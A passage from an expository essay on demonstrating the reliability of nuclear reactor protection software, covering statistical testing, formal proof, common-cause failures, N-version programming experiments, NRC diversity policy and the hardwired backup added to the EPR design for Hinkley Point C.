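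Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper is often cited as setting a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for software. They rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the debate, saying that a single limit for all software would be absurd because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, takes a similar position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

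This seems better than refusing all numbers or accepting any number that a safety case needs. A laboratory can test a claim of 1 in 1,000 for a trip system, but not a claim of one failure in a billion hours for a large program that has never been in service.

### Whether the tests resemble real demands

The formula assumes the tests are a fair sample of the demands the plant will make. Suppose a program always fails on one unusual kind of transient, which makes up one in 100,000 of the tests but one in 1,000 of the real demands. A run of 46,050 tests has a 63% chance of missing the fault. The tester would then report a pfd below 1 in 10,000, although the true figure is 1 in 1,000.

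*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy tries to meet the assumption at British nuclear stations. Engineers build an operational profile, a model of how the plant will use the device, and draw tests from it at random. They make sure that earlier tests don't influence later ones. They also need an oracle, an independent way to decide whether each response was correct. For a new controller on a steam pressure relief valve, they compared its behaviour with that of a model controller and of the obsolete unit it replaced.

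Profiles involve a good deal of judgement. For relays protecting the motors of gas circulators, which drive coolant through a reactor, EDF considered four operating situations, such as start-up and normal running. In each, it gave four types of electrical fault equal weight. The equal weights look more like a reasonable convention than a measurement of how often each fault occurs. The tests supported a pfd below 1 in 100 with high confidence. They cost £50,000–70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic.

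In another case, such tests found a fault in a detector that had to raise an alarm when the strain on a structure changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. It missed some changes just above that limit. The engineers found that the device rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which the manufacturer had not documented. A rise of 65 units spread evenly over seven seconds is only about 46 units in any five, so it would not trigger the alarm. EDF reconfigured the device and ran a fresh set of tests without a failure. The original plan had called for more than 3,000 tests.

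Faster computers have made it feasible to run very large numbers of tests on emulators. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each test result is correct. If the oracle has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong in a way that hides the program's failures, running ten times as many tests does not reduce that chance.

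### The same calculation for a relay

The water heater's cut-out had an average pfd of λT/2, with λ now the rate of dangerous hidden faults and T the time between proof tests. Take a relay that fails dangerously twice in ten million hours, a value chosen for illustration. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, its pfd is

0.0000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00088, or about 9 in 10,000

That is only slightly better than 1 in 1,000, a level that software can demonstrate with 4,600 failure-free tests. Simple hardware therefore has an advantage in how engineers can support and improve its reliability figure, but no great advantage in the figure itself.

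The relay's failure rate can be estimated from identical relays already in service elsewhere. The reasoning behind the test formula also applies to running time, so 4.6/λ hours of service without a failure give 99% confidence that the rate is below λ. For this relay that is 23 million hours, or about 2,600 relays working for a year. An industry that uses thousands of the same relay can collect that much data. Protection software for a new reactor may be installed in very few places, and evidence from another plant counts fully only if that plant runs the same version and makes similar demands on it.

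The operator can also lower the relay's pfd by testing more often. Monthly tests reduce it to about 7 in 100,000. Frequent testing also lowers the pfd from faults in a computer's physical components, but it does little about software bugs, because repeating the same proof test is unlikely to reveal a bug that the test missed the first time.

The relay formula, λT/2, is also limited, because it covers only physical failures. Its result is the same even if someone wires the relay to the wrong contact or mounts the thermostat in a cool corner of the tank. An engineer can use it as the whole pfd only after ruling out design errors by other means, which is usually possible for a simple circuit.

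### Darlington and Sizewell B

Darlington, an Ontario nuclear station with CANDU reactors, was one of two nuclear projects that ran into these limits early. Its computerised shutdown systems delayed licensing. Littlewood and colleagues found that such computers in Canada, France and Britain mostly performed well in service, but that it was very difficult to demonstrate beforehand that they would.

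Littlewood and colleagues also cite the operating record of the trip computers in CANDU reactors, which had run for 288 computer-years by 1991. Every computer failure had been safe, whereas about one in four failures in the conventional parts of the same systems was potentially dangerous. The computers checked themselves continuously and converted their own faults into safe failures, without causing any false reactor trips.

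This is good evidence that relays are not always safer. It is weaker evidence about bugs, because self-checks mostly catch broken components, and a fault in the trip logic might appear only during a particular kind of real demand.

Sizewell B, a reactor on the east coast of England, has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hardwired secondary system. A minister told the British Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The plant's safety case originally required the primary system to have a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000.

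Analysts checked the code with MALPAS, a tool that examines a program mathematically without running it. This was the largest exercise of its kind attempted up to then, but the tool could not handle some of the more complex parts of the code. Engineers also tested the system intensively, though the tests before licensing were not a representative sample of real demands, so the formula did not apply to them.

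According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that all this evidence supported a figure of 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that the weaker figure was enough. A statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the size required for the original claim of 1 in 10,000, took place only after licensing.

The tenfold reduction was a judgement, as no one calculated the figure of 1 in 1,000 from the analysis, tests and development records. Littlewood accepts that experts will have to keep combining such evidence informally to some degree. The simple secondary system is therefore more valuable, because the case for its reliability depends less on this kind of judgement.

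Littlewood suggests that an assessor might be 99% sure that a simple backup contains no design fault at all, though nobody would believe that of 100,000 lines of code. It is more plausible that the remaining 1% chance of a fault is independent of the primary system's failures than that two imperfect programs fail independently of each other.

### Can proof replace testing?

A successful proof covers every input, including those no tester thought of, so it can provide evidence that testing cannot. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can also find faults that years of service have not exposed. The safety consultancy Adelard analysed the code of a mature, widely used industrial control module and got 2,462 findings in 165,785 lines. The analysts had first translated the program from an older language, and the findings aren't necessarily dangerous bugs, but they leave many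 open questions about a product with a long record.

The EPR programme therefore used code analysis as well as testing. The companies planned to apply MALPAS to nearly all of the protection software. They also planned to compare the source code of the core units with the compiled version that the machine runs, to check whether the compiler had introduced a fault. MALPAS could not analyse one module, which configures the software for its particular task, so analysts would work backwards from its code to establish what it does. *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, in Modern Power Systems, described the work for the British reactors as the biggest formal proof yet with MALPAS.

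In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed in practice. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, and objections based on program size are now weaker.

Their other objection is that a proof shows only that a program matches its formal specification, which may be wrong about the plant. If the specification puts the trip at 130 °C when the tank is dangerous at 100 °C, a flawless proof will confirm that the program trips at 130 °C. Better provers would not catch this error, and neither would tests that take their expected results from the same specification.

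A proof gives grounds for believing that a program has no faults of a certain kind, but it can't be used to estimate how often the program will fail if the proof is mistaken. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. With such data, an assessor could quantify the doubt that remains after a proof. For now, it is sensible to use both proof, to search for faults everywhere, and statistical tests, to check the finished system against realistic demands.

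### When hardware stops being simple

Hardwired systems have design errors too. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of industrial pipework and vessels in which design faults caused 23% of accidents. Littlewood and Strigini argue that replacing software with hardware is usually no solution, because a complex function may be as hard to validate in hardware as in a program. They concede that working in hardware can discipline designers, who have to leave out features that would be easy to add in software.

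Testing every input combination is practical only for small circuits. A relay circuit with ten on-off inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible combinations. At one per second, a technician can test them all in 17 minutes, without needing statistics. With 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations, and the same test takes 34 years. If some relays stay closed after a signal has gone, the circuit also has memory, so the order of the inputs matters too.

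Physical failures also add up. A trip that needs 100 of the relays described above to work, with no redundancy, has a pfd of about 8 in 100, compared with 9 in 10,000 for a single relay. Designers can reduce this with parallel channels and de-energise-to-trip circuits, but those add parts and opportunities for wiring mistakes.

The evidence therefore supports keeping systems small more than it supports using relays. A trip program with a few lines of code and no operating system could be easier to check than a room full of relays. A practical advantage of hardwiring is that a single cut-out tends to stay small, because every extra function needs more parts and wiring.

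## Common-cause failure and backup by a different technology

Even a small cut-out sometimes fails, so designers often put a second one behind it. An identical second cut-out protects well against a broken part, but not against a systematic fault, because both cut-outs contain the same fault. A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate channels from one shared cause.

The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. When a number grew too large for the active unit to handle, the unit shut itself down as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023, *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*).

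### What shared failures do to the arithmetic

Suppose that two protection systems each have a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and that either can trip the plant. If they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each system's failures disables both systems at once. If p is the pfd of one system, the chance that both fail is

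βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide by chance. With 5% of failures shared, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The pair therefore fails about once in 20,000 demands, fifty times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that both systems fail |
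|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A third copy hardly helps, because it reduces only the second term. If 5% of failures are shared, any number of copies would still fail together about once in 20,000 demands. The water heater's two-out-of-three vote has the same weakness. Its pfd is 1 in 10,000 if the channels are independent, but about 1 in 3,000 if they share 5% of their failures.

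The right value of β depends on the kind of fault. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) explains why redundant hardware is less likely than redundant software to fail all at once. Relays with the same weakness still differ a little in manufacture, surroundings and use, so they tend to fail at different times. Identical programs receive nearly the same inputs at nearly the same moment, so they all reach the bug together, and β for that kind of failure is close to 100%. Wyman and Johnson add that good quality control can make simultaneous hardware failures more likely, because it makes the units more alike.

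### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If copies share bugs, separate teams could write separate programs and let them vote. This is N-version programming, and its promised benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), put that assumption to the test. (This is the same Leveson who later investigated the Therac-25.)

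Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The experimenters then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a twenty-eighth, heavily tested program.

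Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. At least three programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Running the two together would have been no safer against that fault than running the better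 one alone. Using programmers at two universities did not help much either, since the shared faults in the first analysis all involved versions from both.

Voting still reduced the failure rate. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 1 in 25,000 for a three-version vote, compared with about 1 in 1,400 for a single version. If versions with the same failure counts had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 1 time in 900,000 on average. In the beta-factor model, the observed result corresponds to a β of around 5%.

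Knight and Leveson wrote their reply because Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students had attacked their experiment. The critics considered the student programmers' methods casual, the 200 acceptance tests too few and the problem too small, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six versions in six languages, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

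Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as they had found in many cases. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their own programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were published.

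The best evidence on the dispute came from a NASA team led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the team's study of 20 versions developed by a method close to UCLA's. Again, the versions did not fail independently. A three-version vote reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, so voting again helped, but much less than independence would predict.

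Ashmore and colleagues point out that these experiments used small programs, mostly written by students, and so can't supply a value of β for a reactor. They add that nobody knows how a strict aviation-style development process would change the result. They also cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website, which found that extra versions help less as each version becomes more reliable. This suggests that extra versions would help less in protection systems, whose programs are supposed to be very reliable already. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment could establish that versions fail independently at the reliability aircraft need.

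The other traditional objection to N-version programming, its cost, is now much weaker. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models write programs cheaply. It is still unclear whether the versions fail independently, since programs written by one model might share more mistakes than those written by 27 students.

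### Why a relay makes a better partner than a second program

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. If that is right, a backup should avoid the hard parts. A relay or an analogue comparator often can, because it only has to detect when one quantity passes a limit. It also does not use the main system's compiler, operating system or processor.

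*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), a guide for the US regulator, NRC, ranks the ways in which two designs can differ. It puts a different technology first, such as analogue instead of digital, then a different approach within one technology, then a different arrangement of components. Some apparent differences add little diversity, because two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels, and changing the programming language has little effect on a program's logic. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) turned this ranking into three strategies: analogue with digital, two kinds of digital device such as a microprocessor and a gate array, or two makes of microprocessor.

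These rankings are engineering judgement. Knight and Leveson compared programs only with other programs, so their results are a reason to expect less from a second program but do not measure how much better a relay circuit would do. The 2010 report also offers a method for scoring a design's diversity, but the NRC's guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), warns that nobody has benchmarked the method. The argument for a relay backup rests more on its simplicity, which lets an assessor be nearly certain that it has no design fault, as at Sizewell B.

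A backup that uses a different technology still needs to be independent of the main system. The Space Shuttle had four identical main computers and a fifth with different software, but all five synchronised to a common clock. Wyman and Johnson describe a launch that controllers called off minutes before lift-off because a synchronisation problem made the four main computers appear to fail.

### The American rule since 1993

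In April 1993, with computerised protection systems expected, NRC's staff proposed a four-point policy. Applicants would have to assess their designs for common-cause failures and analyse how the plant would cope if such a failure coincided with each accident in its safety analysis. If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, they would have to provide a diverse means of doing the same job or an equivalent one. Finally, the control room would need displays and manual controls for the most critical functions, independent of and diverse from the computers. The staff wanted these controls to be safety-grade, and its text included the words "shall be hardwired".

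The commissioners approved most of the policy that July but deleted the term "safety-grade" and found the details too prescriptive. They made hardwiring general guidance, with the agency to judge case by case whether it was practical. They also classed common-cause failures as less likely than the accidents a plant must be designed for, so applicants could analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones.

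Applicants found the assessments difficult, partly because NRC had not made clear how much diversity was enough. NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) proposed letting an applicant use a risk assessment to justify having no diverse automatic backup, even for a system of high safety significance. NRC staff did not think anyone could yet estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. An applicant could therefore assume a pessimistic probability and show that the plant's risk would rise very little, but could not argue that good design had made the failure improbable.

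The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted the same flexibility for the manual controls. The staff refused because operators would need those controls to actuate critical functions by hand if a shared fault disabled the computers.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the commissioners, generally supported the proposal. But in its letter on *SECY-22-0076* (2022), the committee pointed out that the new text omitted the paragraphs with the hardwiring language. It was concerned about failures that software makes possible, such as unintended functions, a processor that locks up silently, or a program that does not finish all its safety tasks within its time slot. The committee considered a manual way to start critical safety functions, "not dependent on software", an important principle. It asked the commissioners to confirm that any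 1993 positions the new policy did not change still applied.

NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) confirmed the commissioners' less strict position that diverse displays and controls do not have to be hardwired. The policy still requires independent and diverse controls for manual actuation. The commissioners also relaxed the policy more than the staff had proposed. Applicants can now consider risk when deciding which functions are critical, and can propose a different approach if the plant's design provides a comparable level of safety.

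The 2024 guidance adds that manual controls used as the backup should connect downstream of any equipment that the shared fault could disable, and that operators must have enough time to use them. An applicant can also rule out a common-cause failure by testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, which is practical only for small circuits. Another possible defence is a watchdog timer that does not depend on the main software and puts the equipment in its safe state if the software stops responding.

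American policy therefore requires independence and diversity but leaves the choice of technology to the applicant. Hardwiring is an easy way to meet the requirement. British, Finnish and French regulators had to make similar choices about the EPR.

### The objections to more diversity

The strongest opposition comes from the electricity industry. EPRI, whose 2010 report EDF helped to write, argues that diversity always adds complexity and gives limited protection against errors in the requirements. It would put more effort into defensive design, which is meant to remove whole classes of bugs or prevent the conditions that trigger them. For example, a program can repeat one fixed sequence of steps in every cycle, so that the way it runs changes as little as possible in an emergency. Such measures usually add no complexity, whereas a second system needs its own design, testing and maintenance.

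The complexity a backup adds depends on what it has to do. On the water heater, a second cut-out with its own contactor in series can open the circuit whatever the first one does, so the two need no coordination. An emergency cooling pump is harder to back up, because it must start on some occasions and stay off on others. If the main system and the backup send it different commands, a device has to select one, and both systems then depend on that device. NRC tells its reviewers to check these priority arrangements. EPRI's objection is therefore much stronger for equipment that has to start than for a simple trip.

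The point about requirements largely holds for N-version programming, because every version follows the same specification. Wyman and Johnson also reject the method partly for this reason. Like Leveson, they believe that requirements cause much more trouble than coding.

A backup can have different requirements from the main system. Preckshot recommends measuring a different physical quantity, because an accident can distort the readings the main system relies on. In a boiling-water reactor, for example, some faults raise both the pressure and the neutron flux (the density of the flow of neutrons in the core), so a trip on either could catch them. This protects against some mistakes in the requirements, but not against an accident that nobody considered and neither measurement reveals.

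### What has failed together in practice

Hardwired equipment has also had serious common-cause failures, which gives EPRI some support. Wyman and Johnson describe the trip breakers at Salem, a nuclear plant in New Jersey. A spring was supposed to open each breaker when its holding coil lost voltage, but the pivots lacked lubrication and the spring was too weak to overcome the friction. All the breakers had the same flaw, and none would trip on low voltage. A relay backup feeding the same breakers would not have helped, so the diversity has to extend to the part that does the physical work.

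HFA relays, a type common in protection systems, had a similar problem. After years energised in tight enclosures, their coil parts cracked or melted, and vaporised insulation settled on the contacts. At many plants, some relays then stayed in the energised position when their current stopped, which defeats a de-energise-to-trip design.

At one boiling-water reactor, 76 of 185 control rods did not fully insert. Reactors of this design push their rods in with water, which then drains into a discharge volume that must be nearly empty beforehand. Poor drainage or a partial failure of the air supply could leave water there and obstruct the rods. The designers had assumed that the air supply would fail completely, which would have been safe. A second set of trip logic could not have inserted those rods, whatever technology it used, but a different way of stopping the chain reaction could have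 compensated. US design criteria require two reactivity control systems that work on different principles.

Different technologies can also fail together because they share a location. A flood, for example, can disable both the relays and the computers in a room. *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013) includes the natural disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant among its nine case histories.

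At Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, several programmable controllers set the order in which equipment would connect to the emergency diesel generators. They ran regular self-tests, which were supposed to stop if a real demand arrived. A software bug prevented this, and on one occasion a demand arrived while all the controllers were testing. Fortunately, that demand was itself part of a test. The case counts against relying only on defensive features, since self-testing is one of them and here it contained the fault.

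EPRI says operating experience has shown that other aspects of installing and managing digital systems are more troublesome than the software itself. Wyman and Johnson cite an NRC study of digital failures at US plants from 1990 to 1993, which found that software errors were one of the main causes. Both claims can be true, because the NRC study covered all failures of digital systems, and a software error is a common-cause failure only if it disables several channels at once. The published cases are selected examples, so they can't show whether spending a given sum on diversity would prevent more failures than spending it on better design.

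A long record without trouble is poor evidence that copies of the same system won't fail together. In June 2020, an Airbus A330 touched down at Taipei and all three of its primary flight control computers failed at almost the same time, disabling the ground spoilers, reverse thrust and automatic braking. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without showing this problem. The crew braked manually and stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

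## The hardwired backup in the EPR reactors

The EPR design that EDF and AREVA first submitted for British approval ran all its control and safety systems on software. By the end of the review in 2012, the design also had a hardwired backup. The regulator's published assessments record why the companies added it and which issues remained unresolved.

### Two computer platforms from one company

In the original design, a class 1 protection system running on the Teleperm XS computer platform would trip the reactor and start the emergency cooling. If it failed, a class 2 Safety Automation System could perform some of the same functions. That system and the class 3 system that controls the plant in normal operation ran on another platform, SPPA-T2000. The same company had originally developed both platforms.

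EDF and AREVA claimed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 100,000 for the processing shared by Teleperm XS functions, and 1 in 10,000 for SPPA-T2000. ONR considered these claims very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate. Nuclear standards and guidance normally limit such claims to 1 in 10,000, which the Teleperm XS claim went beyond. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would also have needed years of failure-free testing.

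The safety case also depended on the two platforms failing independently, which was doubtful given their shared origin. EDF and AREVA later found in their own analysis that the platforms shared some hardware and software components. They committed to replacing some firmware in one platform and a communications chip in the other.

The systems were also heavily interconnected. Lower-class systems could write to the protection system. For example, operators would have used a class 3 workstation to set "permissives", the signals that enable or block a protective function according to the state of the plant. British practice normally allows data to flow only from a safety system to lower-class systems. ONR judged that the connections significantly compromised the protection system's independence. It also objected that the control room had no class 1 displays or manual controls.

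Unlike the operator of Sizewell B, the companies could not simply lower their reliability claims for the computers. Their study found that with more credible figures, the plant's estimated risk would probably approach or exceed the regulator's basic safety levels, so something else had to make up for any shortfall in the computers' reliability.

### The same product from three systems

British inspectors raised the problem as a formal regulatory issue in April 2009. According to *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (2024), the regulator's review of its own part in the design changes, they advised that a hardwired backup might be a solution. EDF and AREVA agreed to add one, which they called the Non-Computerised Safety System, and to reduce both original claims.

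| System | Technology | Original pfd claim | Revised pfd claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system | Teleperm XS computers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safety Automation System | SPPA-T2000 computers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-Computerised Safety System | Hardwired electronics | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| All systems together, if independent | | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The total claim did not change, but engineers can hope to support each of the revised claims. The programme of 50,000 tests could support the claim for the protection system. The Safety Automation System's permitted probability of failure is now 100 times higher than it was originally. The backup is also a class 2 system, but its claim is ten times better than the 1 in 100 that ONR accepts for a class 2 computer.

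The revised figure also depends less on the two computers being independent of each other. Suppose one in ten failures of the protection system also disables the Safety Automation System. Under the original claims, both would fail on about one demand in a million, which is a thousand times the product of their claimed failure probabilities. Under the revised claims, with an independent backup, all three systems would fail on about one demand in 92 million, which is 11 times the product of their claimed failure probabilities.

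That result still holds only if the backup is independent of the computers. If one in ten of the failures that disable both computers also disabled the backup, all three would fail on about one demand in 900,000. The most important question about the new design is therefore what the backup shares with the computers.

To protect independence, EDF and AREVA also removed the two-way network link between the protection system and the class 3 systems, and gave operators a class 1 display for setting permissives. A few hardwired signals from lower-class systems still enter the protection system, and ONR asked for evidence that none of them could disable it. A design change removed one of these signals, which was used for testing an emergency feedwater pump. In another case, a safety function relied on two inputs that must always be opposite, so a fault that set both on or both off could interfere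 with it. The companies answered that this fault would raise an alarm.

### What the backup does

According to EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for the design, the backup's main purpose is to bring the plant to a stable, non-hazardous state after all the computerised systems have failed. It can trip the reactor and turbine automatically and start some of the emergency equipment. Operators then use its manual controls to keep the plant safe until the computers are working again. ONR's assessment assumes that operators will not need to act in the first 30 minutes.

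The backup has four sets of equipment in separate electrical divisions, and it acts when at least two of the four agree. The divisions exchange votes over wires, with isolating devices between them. The design requires that no computer fault can prevent the backup from working.

Inside the backup, the signals up to the voting stage are de-energise-to-trip, so a lost signal counts as a vote to act. The final outputs are energise-to-trip, so the backup has to send current to the reactor's trip breakers to open them and to the switchgear to start the emergency equipment. A broken output wire could therefore go unnoticed, as in that version of the water heater.

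Accepting that risk helps the backup avoid false trips, as the safety report requires, because a broken output wire cannot cause one if the output needs current to act. Each division has both an AC and a DC power supply, which makes a complete loss of power less likely. ONR still wanted an assessment of how a power loss inside the backup would affect plant safety, and confirmation that an action, once triggered, would continue until an operator reset it.

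### Developing and testing UNICORN

No suitable platform was ready to use, so AREVA TA (now TechnicAtome) developed one, UNICORN, from existing electronic modules. EDF and AREVA describe its safety modules as based mostly on magnetic dynamic logic, the pulse-based technology described earlier, and on discrete components.

Some of UNICORN's peripheral equipment uses software. A gateway sends the backup's status to the plant's computer network through a one-way link, and a data logger keeps records. Engineers also design the circuits in a software tool similar to Microsoft Visio, and another tool translates the drawings into a program that simulates how the circuits will respond. An error in these design tools could put a wrong connection into the finished circuit, even though the circuit itself cannot crash like a computer. ONR asked for the tools to be retested whenever their version changed.

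When ONR accepted the outline of the backup in 2013, its reliability figure was still provisional. The companies had calculated it for one representative function, using data from modules they planned to develop further. They had not finished designing the platform, so they could not yet compare it in detail with the two computer platforms.

Progress after that was slow. In *NNB GenCo Ltd* (2014), an assessment named after the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, the regulator rated the station's control-system safety case "below standard", partly because several safety systems were still being developed. The regulator was not rating the backup itself, and the company was already planning a major revision of the safety case before it asked for permission to build the reactor.

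In September 2024, nearly fourteen years after the original regulatory issue was closed, ONR inspected the testing of the backup. It chose the system partly because UNICORN was a first-of-a-kind platform designed specifically for Hinkley Point C. TechnicAtome had tested version 2.0 to find problems early. The final version, 2.1, would go through full factory acceptance tests before delivery to the site.

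The inspector rated the arrangements satisfactory but found two problems to fix before the version 2.1 tests. One was a fault in the tool that generated checksums, the short codes used to trace which test scenarios and reports belonged together. The company also needed a formal process for checking the scenarios. The inspection is good evidence that the testing was well organised, but the inspector did not examine whether the backup achieves its claimed pfd of 1 in 1,000.

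### Shared sensors and actuator modules

A hardwired backup is not fully independent if it shares inputs with the systems it backs up. In the EPR, electronic conditioning modules take the signal from a sensor, clean it up and distribute it to several systems. ONR pointed out that a failure in these modules could affect the protection system, the Safety Automation System and the backup together. Most of the modules use conventional electronics, but some, such as those for thermocouples, contain computers.

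ONR also found that many protective actions depended on a single measured quantity, whichever of the three systems initiated them. EDF and AREVA replied that in most of these cases there was no suitable alternative quantity, but they agreed to measure the same quantity in two different ways where practicable. Sizewell B, for example, measures pressure both with strain gauges and with transformers whose output changes as their core moves.

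The companies considered giving each of the three systems its own sensors, but preferred to let the backup share sensors with the Safety Automation System. They provisionally estimated that the plant risk would be acceptable with this arrangement. ONR required detailed calculations before the builders poured the safety-related concrete for the reactor buildings, because a third set of sensors could change the layout.

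A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that each group of sensors fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, the best figure that the companies' method allows for one type of sensing channel, and that the groups fail independently. With their own logic failures included:

- The protection system fails on about 2 in 10,000 demands.
- The other two systems fail together on about 1.1 in 10,000 demands, mostly because they share sensors.
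- All three fail on about 1 demand in 45 million.

The 1 in a billion figure covers only the logic. With three separate groups of sensors, the result for the whole arrangement would be about 1 in 450 million. Sharing one group makes it about ten times worse.

In a few cases, the first proposal put one type of conditioning module in two of the four divisions and the other type in the remaining two. If all the modules of one type failed while a third division was under maintenance, only one division would still work, but the vote requires two. EDF and AREVA rearranged the modules to avoid this.

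Different systems can also send commands to the same actuator, such as a pump or valve, and a priority module selects which command takes effect. These modules use relays and contactors, with no software, and ONR considered their correct operation to be of very high safety significance. EDF and AREVA introduced two types, one for divisions 1 and 2 and the other for divisions 3 and 4. ONR asked what would happen if one type failed while one of the divisions using the other type was out of service for maintenance. The companies replied that they planned no routine maintenance on the modules, but ONR noted that this did not fully cover maintenance on the systems that send them commands.

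One diagram of the architecture showed the outputs of the protection system and the hardwired backup passing through an interface on the SPPA-T2000 platform. If the plant had been built that way, the backup's signals would have had to pass through a computer to reach the equipment it was supposed to control. ONR treated the diagram as a discrepancy for the companies to correct.

### Different solutions in Finland and France

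British, Finnish and French regulators objected in a joint statement to the lack of independence in the EPR's control systems. All three countries then required improvements, but the resulting designs differed.

Like Hinkley Point C, Olkiluoto 3 in Finland has a hardwired backup. The Finnish design already included it when British inspectors were examining the UK design, and ONR took this as a sign that adding one would not require disproportionate effort. Flamanville 3 in France has no such backup. Its designers instead duplicated some safety functions across the two computer platforms. ONR's 2024 review explains that the French design was further advanced when the regulators issued their statement, and that the French solution aimed at a similar outcome.

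The two solutions protect against somewhat different failures. If one computer platform fails at Flamanville, the other can still perform the duplicated functions. A fault common to both platforms could disable both copies, whereas a hardwired backup would still work if its sensors and actuators did. The French approach may have been reasonable for a plant at that stage, because a late redesign costs money and can introduce mistakes. The comparison is good evidence that three regulators saw a real problem, but it does not show that a hardwired backup was the only acceptable solution.

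### Was one in a billion a sensible target?

In Nuclear Engineering International, John Bickel, an American nuclear engineering consultant, criticised the EPR's original figures on different grounds. He argued that it makes little sense to seek a pfd of 1 in a billion for the trip logic when the control rods may jam on between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 demands.

Bickel's formula for the chance that a reactor fails to shut down is

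(sensors + logic + trip breakers) × backup + control rods

where each term is a probability of failure and the backup can be an operator or another automatic system. Bickel used 1 in 10,000 for the sensors, 1.4 in 100,000 for the breakers, 1 in 100 for an operator and 1.2 in a million for the rods. With logic that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, the total is 3.3 in a million. With perfect logic, it is still 2.3 in a million.

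Bickel used risk models for four American plants and found no measurable reduction in the frequency of core damage once the trip logic's probability of failure on demand fell below about 5 in 10,000. Bickel therefore proposed that value as a realistic target for computerised trip logic and argued that operating records could support it.

Those records came from a family of American protection computers first used in the late 1970s. Errors in calibration, hardware and data handling outweighed software errors by more than 30 to 1. The only latent software error was in an update that could leave the computer relying indefinitely on the last good reading after both a sensor and its spare had failed. The error went unnoticed for about 2,700 hours. One observed error is too little evidence to say much about rare bugs, especially in a different and more complex system.

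Bickel also gave two examples of design errors in relay logic at Millstone 1, an American reactor. In one, the failure of a single time-delay relay could have stopped the emergency generators from powering the plant's main equipment. In the other, crossed wires would have sent emergency cooling water to the broken pipe instead of the intact one. Both errors went undetected for about ten years. UNICORN is a new platform, so its owners cannot assume it is free of such mistakes just because it has no software.

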